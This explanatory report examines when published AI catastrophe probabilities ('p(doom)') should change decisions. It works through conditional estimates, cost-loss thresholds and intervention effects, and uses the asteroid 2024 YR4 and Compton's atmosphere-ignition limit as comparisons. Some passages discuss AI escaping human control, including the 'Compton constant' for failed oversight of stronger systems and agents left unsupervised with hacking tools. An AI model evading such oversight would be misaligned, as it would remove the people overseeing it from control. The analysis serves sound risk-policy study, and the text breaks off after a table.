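# When do headline catastrophe probabilities change decisions?

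## What a headline catastrophe probability states

A headline catastrophe probability is a single figure for the chance that some disaster happens by some date, with no conditions attached. People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) have traded such figures for years under the half-joking name p(doom), short for "probability of doom". One reached a much wider public in September 2026. Evan Hubinger leads the team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that works on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He wrote on X that AI could kill all humans, and added: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reprinted the post, in which Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more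 capable than any person, and was not clearly on track to have one. He was backing Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives.

Suppose a government minister believes the post and is considering a bill that would make AI companies let outsiders test their models before release. The minister now has a reason to care about the subject, but no way to tell whether outside testing would lower the 10% to 5% or leave it unchanged. A company board could accept the figure in full and still approve a new model much like today's, because Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low and his figure concerns systems that nobody has built yet. A student choosing a career would probably get more from the remark about the missing plan than from the percentage, because the remark points to work that somebody needs to do.

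### What the speaker has to fix

A catastrophe probability of "10%" has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies which outcome it covers, by what date, whether it is conditional on somebody building very powerful AI, and how the speaker assumes society will respond.

A headline probability of "doom" can refer to different outcomes. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some people use the word to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define extinction as the disappearance of every living human, and permanent disempowerment as the lasting loss of humanity's influence over civilization's direction, possibly while people continue to live in comfort. They argue that each needs its own case. Humans live all over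 the globe in very different circumstances, and some would adapt even to an unprecedented disaster, so an argument for extinction has to explain why nobody would survive. Disempowerment could happen without a disaster, if humans gradually handed over decisions. A person can therefore put disempowerment at 30% and extinction at 1% without contradicting themselves.

Forecasting studies often use a lower threshold than extinction, such as the death of more than 10% of humanity. A consistent forecaster must give that event at least as high a probability as extinction, because extinction also kills more than 10%. Loss of control has no such fixed relation to either event, because it might leave everyone alive.

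The date attached to a probability is easily misreported. Coxon wrote that the builders of AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", or about 2030, whereas Hubinger's estimate covers the decade to 2036. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined the two posts. It attributed Hubinger's figure to Coxon and made the deadline six years earlier, although the summary underneath gave the correct person and period.

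The yearly risk implied by a probability also depends on the period it covers. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that he used to place the danger 30 to 50 years away, later 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI教父”辛顿*, 2026). A 10% chance spread evenly over thirty years is about 0.35% a year, while the same chance spread over ten years is about 1% a year. Someone who kept saying "10%" while shortening the period from thirty years to ten would triple their estimate of the yearly risk, and few listeners would notice.

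A headline probability also depends on what people will build and when. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote that if people build superintelligence before alignment becomes more robust, he expects them to lose control of it for good. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) printed this beside other people's percentages, but Christiano's statement is conditional on superintelligence being built and on alignment not having become more robust by then. A reader could accept it and still hold a low headline probability, by expecting that superintelligence is far off or that alignment will improve in time.

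Hubinger's post states no condition, so readers had to guess which systems he had in mind. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport guessed that Hubinger meant a narrow class of AI agents, which companies equip with hacking tools, strip of safeguards and leave running for days without supervision. On that reading there is an easy remedy, which Newport proposed, of no longer building such agents. His guess was not careless, but it fits badly with the post, which refers to superintelligence.

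The BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) notes that Hubinger did not explain how AI would wipe people out. Newport could only guess, and the guess matters for policy. A minister who shared Newport's guess would restrict hacking agents, while one who thought the post was about superintelligence would consider limits on AI that improves itself.

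The assumed response from society is the hardest of the four to work out. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called the underlying risk "pretty high" but argued that the higher it gets, the more likely humanity is to rally against it, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). An estimate based on that view already assumes that people will act to prevent catastrophe. Someone who assumes that society will carry on as it does now could reach a higher figure from the same beliefs about the technology. Maxwell's article opens by giving Hubinger's 10% as the chance "without proper safeguards". That phrase isn't in Hubinger's post, so he may have meant that condition, or he may have averaged over all the safeguards that people could yet adopt.

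### Public estimates side by side

When asked about his p(doom) in September 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that he hated the term and that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) defines p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei's words would also cover a lasting dictatorship or a terrible war. He gave the other 75% to things going "really, really well", which leaves no probability for outcomes in between and suggests that he was roughly dividing good outcomes from bad ones.

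Hinton's 10% to 20% has been reported as the chance of two different outcomes. Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* reports an interview in which he gave it as the chance that AI systems "will take over" and called it a wild guess. By October 2026 the same range was circulating as the chance of human extinction in the coming decades, for instance in 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). The two outcomes could coincide only if a takeover nearly always killed everyone and extinction rarely happened any other way.

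Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, declines to give a number and says any guess is a wild one, but he considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. A person could agree with that ranking while holding almost any view of how large either risk is.

| Person | Figure | Event as described | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | above 10% | AI kills all humans | next decade | Maxwell |
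| Dario Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI takes over | none given | Fortune |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | human extinction | coming decades | 凤凰网 |
| Elon Musk | up to 20% | AI destroys the world | none given | Axios |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.99% | "p(doom)" | none given | Scribner |
| Yann LeCun | declines | doom, as against nuclear holocaust | none given | Scribner |

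Some people who take the danger seriously have concluded that everyone should stop talking about p(doom). People with identical views may give figures as different as 10% and 60% because they define "doom" differently, and two people who both say 10% may agree on nothing else. People also tend to use the number to signal which group they belong to, and it encourages fatalism by making the risk seem like something they can measure but not change.

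The usual way to resolve this ambiguity is to specify the probability more fully. If a speaker names the event, the date, the level of AI and the safeguards, other people can compare the figure with their own and find out where they disagree. This takes several numbers, though, which are less memorable than a single one.

Specifying what a probability refers to doesn't address where the number came from, and the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes a more serious complaint about that. The essay contrasts p(doom) with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who calculated in 1662 from parish records that about 36 in every 100 children died before their sixth birthday. Anyone could check Graunt's calculations against the next year's burials. A p(doom) of 30% expresses how strongly someone believes that a catastrophe will happen, and neither survival nor catastrophe would prove it wrong.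 The essay recommends that researchers make claims that can be proved wrong, for example that models which pass a safety test will behave differently once conditions change.

The essay goes too far in concluding that such a claim carries no information about the world. Hubinger's job is to study how AI systems go wrong, so his alarm is some evidence, although how much depends on how well people can forecast such things. But the essay's alternative is clearly more useful to someone deciding on a policy, because a regulator who learns that models behave differently under test knows something about how to design the test.

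### Conditional probabilities and the effect of an action

A single headline figure combines several quantities, which an invented example can separate. An analyst defines catastrophe as the death of over 10% of humanity within ten years. The analyst sees a 50% chance that somebody builds AI able to replace people in nearly all work in that time, and assumes for simplicity that no catastrophe happens without such AI. Parliament is debating a rule on outside testing, which has a 50% chance of passing and would not affect whether anyone builds the AI. If somebody does build it, the analyst puts the chance of catastrophe at 18% with the rule in force and 22% without it.

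The average of 18% and 22% is 20%, which is the conditional probability of catastrophe if somebody builds the AI. The unconditional probability, which the analyst would give to a newspaper, is half of that, or 10%. It accounts for both the chance that nobody builds the AI and the chance that the rule passes.

The rule's effect, or intervention effect, is the risk without the rule minus the risk with it. The unconditional risk is 11% without the rule (half of 22%) and 9% with it (half of 18%), so the rule lowers the risk by two percentage points. A minister who heard "10%" before the vote and "9%" after it would credit the rule with only one point, because the analyst's first figure already included a 50% chance that the rule would pass.

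Nobody could work out the two points from the 10% alone. A second analyst might put the chance of catastrophe at 20% with or without the rule, give the newspaper the same 10%, and consider the rule useless.

### Belief, attention and choice

When a prominent person publishes a probability of catastrophe, it can change what other people believe about the risk, how much attention they pay to it, or what they choose to do. This report is about choices, and belief and attention matter here because they can affect choices. But people often change their beliefs or pay more attention without choosing differently. A minister who already supports the testing bill may raise their estimate of the risk from 2% to 10% and still vote the same way.

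Hinton says openly that he wants to draw attention to the risk. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had complained that Hinton's number rested on neither science nor research. 凤凰网 reports that Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening. This answers only part of the complaint, because Hinton still needs the risk to be large enough to justify the alarm. In the BBC interview, he called a figure of 1% foolish while conceding that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. A government weighing that proposal would want to know how much such a body would lower the risk, which can't be inferred from Hinton's 10% to 20%.

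Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained mainly that Coxon's resignation post drew attention without giving readers a choice to make. The post had over 150 million views within two days, and a friend who covers the arts asked Forlini what to do about the coming apocalypse. Forlini had no answer to pass on, because Coxon had named no project to shut down and no law to pass, and had addressed his main appeal to fellow researchers. Forlini still saw value in the post, since it might make it easier for others inside the companies to speak. The political events that followed are another reason not to dismiss the value of attention.

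A headline probability is enough to settle some choices. Hinton makes a comparison with a car, which you would not get into if you heard that it had a 10% chance of rolling over. Axios makes a similar comparison with a Boeing aircraft. In both cases, someone who stays behind avoids the entire risk and loses only a trip, so staying behind lowers their risk by the full headline figure. Anthropic's board cannot avoid the entire risk by stopping work, because the company's rivals would carry on. Coxon says that fear of less responsible rivals keeps Anthropic in the race. The board would have to compare Hubinger's figure with the risk if Anthropic dropped out, which could be lower, much the same, or higher.

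## When a probability is high enough to act on

A road manager who hears there is a 30% chance of ice tonight faces a small version of the choice about Hinton's car. Gritting the roads costs money whether or not ice forms, and leaving them untreated risks accidents. Meteorologists analyse such choices with the cost-loss model, which *Predictability and economic value* traces to work by Ångström in 1922.

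### The cost-loss rule

If a disaster has probability p and causes a loss L without protection, someone who does nothing loses pL on average. Someone who buys complete protection loses only its cost, C. Protection is worth buying when C is less than pL, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L. This ratio is the decision threshold, the probability at which the best choice switches from one action to another. In an example from Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!*, protection costs a tenth of the loss, so the user should act whenever the forecast probability is above 10%.

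Grit doesn't prevent every accident, and few measures against a catastrophe would remove all of the risk. If a measure removes only a fraction r of it, the person who acts pays C and still expects to lose (1 − r)pL. Acting is better than doing nothing when C + (1 − r)pL is less than pL. Subtracting (1 − r)pL from both sides leaves C < rpL, so the action is worth taking when

p > C/(rL).

Suppose an action costs 1 unit and halves the risk of a catastrophe that would cost 100. The action is worth taking if the probability of the catastrophe is above 1/(0.5 × 100), or 2%. Someone who puts the probability at 5% expects the action to save 2.5 units, and someone who puts it at 50% expects it to save 25, so both should act even though their estimates differ by a factor of ten. Two people at 1% and 3% are much closer together, but only the second should act, because the first expects to save 0.5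 units and the second expects to save 1.5.

### Choosing among several actions

When only one action is available, every probability above the threshold leads to the same choice. Governments usually have several options at different costs, so differences between high probabilities can change which one they choose. Suppose a minister can pick only one of three policies. Requiring outside testing of AI models costs 1 unit and removes 50% of the risk, a licensing system costs 6 and removes 70%, and a ban on the most powerful systems costs 14 and removes 90%. These figures are invented. The table adds each policy's cost to the expected loss that remains, again assuming that a catastrophe costs 100.

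| Probability without action | Do nothing | Testing | Licensing | Ban | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1.5 | 6.3 | 14.1 | Do nothing |
| 3% | 3 | 2.5 | 6.9 | 14.3 | Testing |
| 5% | 5 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 14.5 | Testing |
| 30% | 30 | 16 | 15 | 17 | Licensing |
| 50% | 50 | 26 | 21 | 19 | Ban |

The people who put the probability at 5% and 50%, who agreed when testing was the only option, now disagree. Licensing costs 5 units more than testing and removes a further 20% of the risk, so it becomes the better choice above a probability of 5/(0.2 × 100), or 25%. By the same calculation, a ban becomes better than licensing above 40%.

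An option has to be compared with the next best one. A campaigner who compared the ban only with doing nothing would support it at any probability above about 16%. At 20%, the ban's total of 16 units is lower than the 20 units for doing nothing, but testing would reduce the total to 11.

### Whether a 1% risk of extinction is enough

People who worry about AI often say that the exact probability hardly matters, because even a 1% chance of extinction would justify action. The forum post *Precise P(doom) isn’t very important for prioritization or strategy* makes a version of this argument. Its author finds it plausible that the risk from AI this century is above 1% and thinks that the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers are below that. AI would then be the most important existential risk (a risk to humanity's survival or long-term future) at any probability from 1% to 99%. The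 author also doubts that the list of worthwhile safety projects would change much over that range.

The argument needs more premises to get from a 1% probability to a particular action. The action has to work, its drawbacks have to be small compared with extinction, and it must not create a comparable danger. Expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability, also has to be the right guide for a loss this extreme.

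The cost premise holds easily for many proposals. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so an action that removed a tenth of that risk would save eight million lives on average. That would justify any plausible bill for outside testing. The premise is less secure for a long delay in AI development, because the delay could itself lead to deaths. Roughly 60 million people die each year, and if advanced AI would prevent one death in ten, each year of delay would lead to about six million deaths. To save as many lives as it lost, a year's delay would have to remove 7.5% of the risk if the risk is 1%, but only 0.75% of it if the risk is 10%. Someone deciding on a delay therefore has good reason to care which probability is right.

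The size of L depends on whom one counts. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and people who include them can estimate a loss so large that almost any ordinary sacrifice seems trivial in comparison. This supports the premise that acting requires little sacrifice relative to L, but it also makes the other premises matter more, because any action that slightly raised another extinction risk would put the same loss at stake.

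The decision also depends on how much of the risk the action removes. In the example with a 2% threshold, the action removed half of it. If it removed only 5%, the threshold would be 20%, and if it removed less than 1%, the action would not be worth taking even if catastrophe were certain. A commenter on the forum post made the same objection, that the most important risk may not be the best one to work on, because its importance has to be multiplied by how much one can change it. The 1% argument gives a value for p but not for r, which has to be estimated separately by comparing the future with the action to the future without it.

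The argument is weakest when an action creates dangers of its own. If an action adds a probability q of an equally large loss, it is worth taking only when rpL is greater than C + qL, so the threshold for p rises to (C/L + q)/r. With the same cost and effectiveness as before, an added risk of one percentage point raises the threshold from 2% to 4%, and an added risk of three points raises it to 8%.

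Slowing down one country's AI companies could be an action of this kind, if a less careful rival took the lead. Another commenter on the post, who works on setting priorities, argued that even the direction of a policy can depend on the number. Governments and companies considering a race to build artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most tasks) have to weigh the danger of an accident against the danger of somebody else misusing the technology. If slowing down has risks too, the direction can depend on how far the risk is above 1%, although a reply claimed that any risk above 1% settles it. A slowdown that halved the risk of an accident but added one percentage point of risk from a rival would do net harm if the accident risk were 1%, because it would remove only half a point. If the accident risk were 10%, the slowdown would remove five points and be well worth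 having.

The road manager has a good reason to use expected value, because the same choice comes up on many nights and the rule gives the lowest total bill over a whole winter. This reason doesn't apply to human extinction, which can happen only once. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave another justification in the 1940s. They showed that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of something. But that quantity need not be lives or money, and people can reasonably disagree about how much worse extinction would be than a billion deaths.

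Critics of expected value often point to cases where a tiny probability of a vast loss outweighs everything else, so that a stranger could extract any sum by threatening a large enough disaster. This objection is serious when the probability is one in a trillion but much weaker at 1%, since people routinely insure their homes against less likely events. Most people also dislike large losses, which would make them more willing to pay for protection than expected value implies.

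A more practical worry is that 1% may be the number people give when they cannot rule something out. If they did that for fifty different dangers, the argument would apply to all fifty, and nobody could act on them all. The forum post avoids this by assuming that AI is the only danger above 1%. One commenter suspected that this assumption depended on leaving out disasters such as the collapse of civilization or the death of 90% of humanity.

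### How precise the number has to be

In the same discussion, a commenter suggested that precision finer than a factor of ten probably doesn't matter, and the post's author agreed that this was a better way to put the point. The commenter added that people don't agree even to within a factor of ten, since some think the risk is closer to 0.1% than to 1%, and others would put 1% on the next ten years rather than the next eighty.

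Liron Shapira, who hosts the interview show *Doom Debates*, has defended asking for the number on much the same grounds. More than a third of the show's guests do not accept that the probability lies between 10% and 90%. If everyone did, Shapira would agree that arguing over 30% or 70% was a waste of time. Shapira thinks the question may yield only about one bit of information, as much as a yes-or-no answer, but that this bit is important. In a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball, Tegmark's figure was above 90% and Ball's was below 0.1%. Shapira believes this gap explains most of their disagreement over policy.

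The two positions differ less than they seem to, because Shapira's one bit mostly separates people whose estimates differ by a factor of ten or more. That bit would be enough for the minister with only the testing rule to consider, since Tegmark's figure is far above the 2% threshold and Ball's is far below it. It is harder to know whether the figures caused the policy views, because someone who already distrusts regulation or wants a ban may find reasons for an estimate that supports that view.

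An estimate to within an order of magnitude is too coarse when the threshold falls inside that range, as it did for the people at 1% and 3%. The difference between 30% and 70% in Shapira's example would also matter to a minister with the full menu of options, who should choose licensing at 30% and a ban at 70%. The precision someone needs depends on where their own decision thresholds lie. Someone who has not listed the available actions cannot know whether further argument about the number is worthwhile.

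### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Asteroid-monitoring institutions are among the few that have agreed in advance what they will do when the probability of a disaster reaches a given level. In early 2025 they had to apply their thresholds to a real object for the first time.

Two international bodies share the work. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) consists of observatories and people who calculate orbits, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) consists of space agencies that could try to deflect an asteroid. SMPAG lists the thresholds for responding to a near-Earth object (NEO) in *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018).

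| Action | Probability of impact | Size | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn governments and the public | above 1% | above 10 metres | no limit |
| Start planning for emergencies on the ground | above 10% | above 20 metres | within 20 years |
| Start planning space missions | above 1% | above 50 metres | within 50 years |

SMPAG describes the 1% threshold for warnings as a compromise between alarming people needlessly and telling them too late, and as a number that governments and individuals can understand. It did not derive these thresholds from the cost-loss rule, but they do reflect costs and lead times. Warnings are cheap, and planning a space mission on paper is fairly cheap too. Mission planning also has to begin early, since a mission can take many years. Emergency planning on the ground can wait until astronomers know better which places are in danger, which SMPAG expected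 to be possible once the probability reached around 10%.

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after its closest approach to Earth. Borzych (2025) reviewed the events that followed for NASA in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*. The first calculations gave the asteroid about a 0.05% chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. For most new asteroids, the probability of impact soon falls towards zero, but for 2024 YR4 it kept rising. Each observation narrowed the region the asteroid might pass through, and as long as Earth stayed inside that region, Earth took up a larger share of it.

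On 27 January 2025 the three centres that calculate impact probabilities, in the United States and Europe, agreed that the chance of an impact had passed 1%. NASA told the US emergency agency and other parts of the government the next evening. On 29 January IAWN sent the United Nations and SMPAG its first formal warning outside an exercise, giving a probability of 1.3%, and the UN passed it on to member states a day later. Astronomers thought the asteroid was between 40 and 90 metres across. The asteroid that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 was only about 20 metres across, but it damaged more than 7,200 buildings and injured over 1,500 people.

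SMPAG's threshold for planning missions was also met, at least if the asteroid was in the upper part of that size range. The group met on 31 January and decided it was too early to act. It met again on 5 February, put the probability at 1.6%, and called specific recommendations for missions premature. It planned to reassess around the end of April, when the asteroid would fade from view, or earlier if the threat grew. Borzych explains that the members treated the thresholds as guidance rather than orders and expected to lose little time by waiting for better data.

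They may have been a little too relaxed about the time, but waiting probably made no practical difference. A NASA team later worked out that a spacecraft to inspect the asteroid could in theory have launched in December 2025, so a delay from February to May would have used up about three of the ten months available. However, the engineer who led that analysis said that nobody could yet prepare such a mission so quickly.

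IAWN decided to send another notice if the probability passed 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view (*20th Steering Committee Meeting*, 2025). NASA's centre calculated a peak of 3.1% on 18 February, while the two European centres had 2.8% and 2.3%. Two days later the figure was below 1%. On 24 February, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put the probability at 0.004% and reported no significant chance of an impact for the next century.

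The asteroid could still have hit the Moon, and by June 2025 the probability of that had risen to 4.3%. This was higher than the probability of hitting Earth had ever been, but it triggered no formal warning because the thresholds applied only to impacts on Earth, and neither IAWN nor NASA's planetary defence office had instructions to monitor impacts on the Moon. The James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid again in February 2026, and on 5 March NASA (2026) ruled out a lunar impact. According to AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026), it will miss the Moon by about 22,900 kilometres.

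The record supports thresholds most strongly for the less demanding action, issuing a warning. IAWN sent its warning within two days of the probability passing 1%, during a change of US government, and nobody had to debate whether 1.3% was alarming. For the more demanding action, the threshold led to a meeting, and the members used their judgement. That was sensible, but a threshold that people can set aside gives less protection when they have reasons to prefer delay.

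### Compton's limit for igniting the atmosphere

In a much older story, a single official set a limit on the risk of ending the world. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could start a runaway fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the laboratory at Los Alamos, took the question to Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago part of the American bomb project. As people usually tell it, Compton decided the project should stop if the chance was above three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the first bomb test went ahead in July 1945.

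The evidence for this limit is thin. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* and Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* both trace it to a 1959 magazine article in which the novelist Pearl S. Buck recalled a conversation with Compton. The number has also changed in the retelling. Horgan (2023), in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, gives one in three million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives thirty in a million, which is ninety times as high, and calls the story apocryphal.

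Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, denied that such a probability had ever existed. After a 1975 article repeated the figure, he replied in print that igniting the atmosphere was impossible. In 1991 he told Horgan that Compton had not seen his calculations or the better ones that followed. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that Compton checked a result against a limit.

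The surviving calculation doesn't contain a probability either. In a 1946 report, three scientists from the bomb project compared the energy that fusion in the air would release with the energy that would escape, and found that the losses were always greater. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whose comments Horgan prints, notes that the losses were at worst only about 1.6 times the gains, which the scientists found a little uncomfortable. But the margin would be that narrow only at temperatures far above those of any bomb they had in mind.

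Wellerstein suspects that Bethe later played down how much people had worried. An article by Bethe (1946) gives this some support, since it called public concern about a chain reaction "very well taken" and in need of detailed study. Teller also had another group repeat the work in 1951, before the first test of a hydrogen bomb, and the group reached essentially the same conclusion. The three-in-a-million figure may have been Compton's or Buck's rough way of saying "negligible".

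Even as a story, the limit shows that a person's threshold can be far from what a simple count of expected deaths would suggest. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a chance of three in a million meant some 7,000 expected deaths, far fewer than the war caused each day at its worst. A limit that strict makes sense only for someone who gives extinction much more weight than the deaths of everyone alive, or who refuses to gamble with it at all. In Buck's account, Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk the end of mankind.

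The project could manage without an agreed threshold because the physics made ignition so unlikely that people with very different thresholds would all have gone ahead. Agreement matters much more when the estimate is near the thresholds that reasonable people would choose.

### The Compton constant for AI

Tegmark and three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology drew on the story in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, where they proposed the name "Compton constant" for the probability that a powerful AI escapes human control. The paper studies arrangements in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. It rates the supervisor and the supervised system on a scale like the one for chess players, uses the ratings to estimate how often supervision fails, and looks for the arrangement that fails least often.

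The resulting probability covers one attempt at supervision, so it is not a headline probability for the whole future. If each attempt has a failure probability of p and a new attempt is made every τ months, the chance of keeping control for t months is (1 − p)^(t/τ). With a 1% chance of failure and a new attempt every month, the chance of keeping control for five years is about 55%. With one attempt a year, it is about 95%. The frequency of attempts matters as much as p, and according to the paper, policy could reduce that frequency. The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent and equally risky, but a developer might learn from each one or might supervise a more capable system each time.

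Tegmark says that companies have to calculate the chance of losing control of superintelligent AI before they release it, according to the Guardian report preserved in News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations* reports that he said it isn't enough for companies to feel good about it, and that his own similar calculation came to 90%. He hopes that if several companies agreed on a figure, it would create political pressure for safety measures.

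The proposal would improve on most public estimates because other people could inspect and change the assumptions. But someone would still need to decide, before a company calculated a 3% chance, whether 3% meant stopping. Otherwise, the company could choose a limit that suited its plans. IAWN avoided this problem by agreeing on a 1% threshold years before anyone had seen 2024 YR4.

The estimates would also be much less certain than a calculated orbit. Three centres with different methods calculated the asteroid's path from the same well-tested laws of motion, and new observations soon showed where it was going. Scribner notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. A model of supervision can use data from games and tests with today's systems, but it has to assume that the pattern continues for far more capable ones. Unlike the astronomers, a company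 that calculates the risk of its own product also has a stake in the answer.

People also respond to forecasts about AI in ways that change the risk, whereas publishing the 3.1% estimate could not change the asteroid's path. If a company published a 20% chance of losing control of its next model, public pressure might lead it to add safeguards or cancel the release, and the 20% would then look like a false alarm. A reassuring 0.1% could lead the company to drop safeguards it needed. The company can avoid this problem by tying the trigger to a conditional estimate, such as the probability of losing control if it releases a particular model with a stated set of safeguards. Cancelling the release doesn't change that estimate, but if the company changes the safeguards, it must recalculate. AI companies have mostly tied their triggers to what a model can do, which is easier to test than the probability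 of a catastrophe.

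## The risk and the difference an action makes

Two members of a parliament agree on the risk of an AI catastrophe but will vote against each other on a rule about outside testing. Both put the chance that an AI catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity within ten years at 20% if the law stays as it is. One expects the rule to halve that risk, because testers would catch dangerous behaviour that companies miss. The other expects the rule to do nothing, because the behaviour that matters would appear only after release.

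Their disagreement is about the intervention effect, or delta. If p₀ is the risk without the action and p₁ is the risk with it, then

delta = p₀ − p₁ = r × p₀,

where r, as before, is the fraction of the risk removed. The member who supports the rule puts delta at 10 percentage points, and the opponent puts it at zero. If the rule costs 1 unit and a catastrophe costs 100, as in the earlier examples, the supporter expects the rule to save 10 units and the opponent expects it to save none. If alarming news moved both of them from 20% to 40%, the supporter's delta would double and the opponent's would still be zero. They would get further by finding out how often testers have caught problems before a release.

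People who disagree widely about the risk can also agree on a policy. Suppose an economist puts the risk at 2% and thinks the testing rule would remove three-quarters of it, while an engineer puts it at 40% and thinks the rule would remove a twentieth. Their deltas are 1.5 and 2 percentage points. Either is enough to justify a cost of 1 unit, so both support the rule. It makes sense for the engineer to hold both beliefs, since people often give high figures because they think the problem is hard, and a modest rule does less to solve a hard problem. If the engineer thought the rule would remove only a fiftieth of the risk, the engineer's delta would be 0.8 points, and the engineer would oppose the rule while the economist still supported it.

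Some people with low estimates of the risk from AI still support safety work. *You don't have to be an AI doomer to support AI safety* puts the chance that AI dooms humanity in the next 15 years at 2.76% and backs such work anyway. A large change in someone's estimate can also leave their advice mostly unchanged. In *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?*, Mo Putera describes how the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised his estimate of the risk from about 5% to over 10%. Putera could not tell whether any of Carlsmith's recommendations had changed, because Carlsmith's main conclusion, that the risk is disturbingly large, would have held at both figures. Putera wanted someone to list which actions become right or wrong at which probabilities, but had found no such list.

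### The headline figure as a ceiling

Because r can't exceed 1, delta can't exceed p₀, which means an action can't remove more risk than there is. If p₀ is tiny, we can therefore rule out a costly action without knowing how well it works. For example, if the chance of a catastrophe is one in a million and the loss is 100 units, even perfect protection saves only 0.0001 units on average, so it isn't worth 1 unit. A high p₀ isn't enough to decide whether to act, because delta can be anywhere from zero to p₀, or negative if the action backfires.

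An action can reduce the risk by at most p₀, the probability of catastrophe without that action, but the figure people quote is usually an average over what they expect others to do. Suppose astronomers find a large asteroid that will certainly hit Earth unless a spacecraft deflects it. They are 95% confident that space agencies will launch the spacecraft, and sure that it would work. The headline probability of an impact is then 5%. An official who cancelled the mission because the risk was "only 5%" would raise it to 100%. The mission's delta, the amount by which it reduces the risk, is therefore 100 percentage points, twenty times the headline figure.

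The general relation is short. If a is the chance that somebody takes the action, the headline probability is

p = a × p₁ + (1 − a) × p₀.

Since p₁ can't be negative, p₀ and delta are both at most p/(1 − a). With a headline of 10% and an even chance that a law will pass, the law could reduce the risk by up to 20 percentage points. Someone who campaigns for the law can remove at most 10 points, because making its passage certain lowers the headline only from p to p₁. Someone who wants to stop the law could do more damage than the headline suggests. A low headline is therefore a good reason not to add a costly new measure, but a poor reason to drop one that people already count on.

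### Warnings that defeat themselves

A forecaster who shares Sundar Pichai's view that humanity will rally to prevent a catastrophe may publish a low probability. If people relax because the figure is low, the forecaster's expectation that they would rally will be wrong.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% without a set of safeguards and 2% with them, and a government will require the safeguards only if a respected forecaster publishes a figure of at least 5%. If the forecaster publishes 5% or more, the government acts and the risk is 2%. If the forecaster publishes a lower figure, the government does nothing and the risk is 10%, so no figure the forecaster could publish would be accurate.

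If people respond more gradually, one published figure can be accurate. Suppose publishing a forecast of x% brings the risk to (10 − 0.8x)%. The forecast is then accurate when x = 10 − 0.8x, which gives about 5.6%. Readers could not tell from this figure that the risk would be 2% with full safeguards and 10% if everybody ignored the warning.

Conditional estimates avoid this problem, as they did for a company deciding on a release. The forecaster can publish 10% without the safeguards and 2% with them, and the difference is delta. For AI, it is hard to define "without the safeguards". Companies make their systems more reliable and controllable partly because customers want that, so a future in which nobody works on safety is hard to imagine in any detail. The forecaster has to name particular safeguards and say what else stays the same.

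### Observing a law and causing one

Even a pair of conditional estimates can mislead, because "the risk if the law passes" has two meanings. It can mean the risk you would estimate on learning that the law had passed, or the risk if somebody made it pass. Statisticians write the first as P(A|B) and the second as P(A|do(B)), where A is the catastrophe and B is the law passing.

The risk of catastrophe given that a strict AI law passes doesn't show how much the law changes that risk when its passage is also a sign of something else. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous or calm, and parliaments usually pass strict AI laws only after frightening incidents, which are more common in the dangerous world. All the figures in this table are invented.

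| World | Chance that the law passes | Risk with the law | Risk without the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 80% | 20% | 30% |
| Calm | 10% | 2% | 4% |

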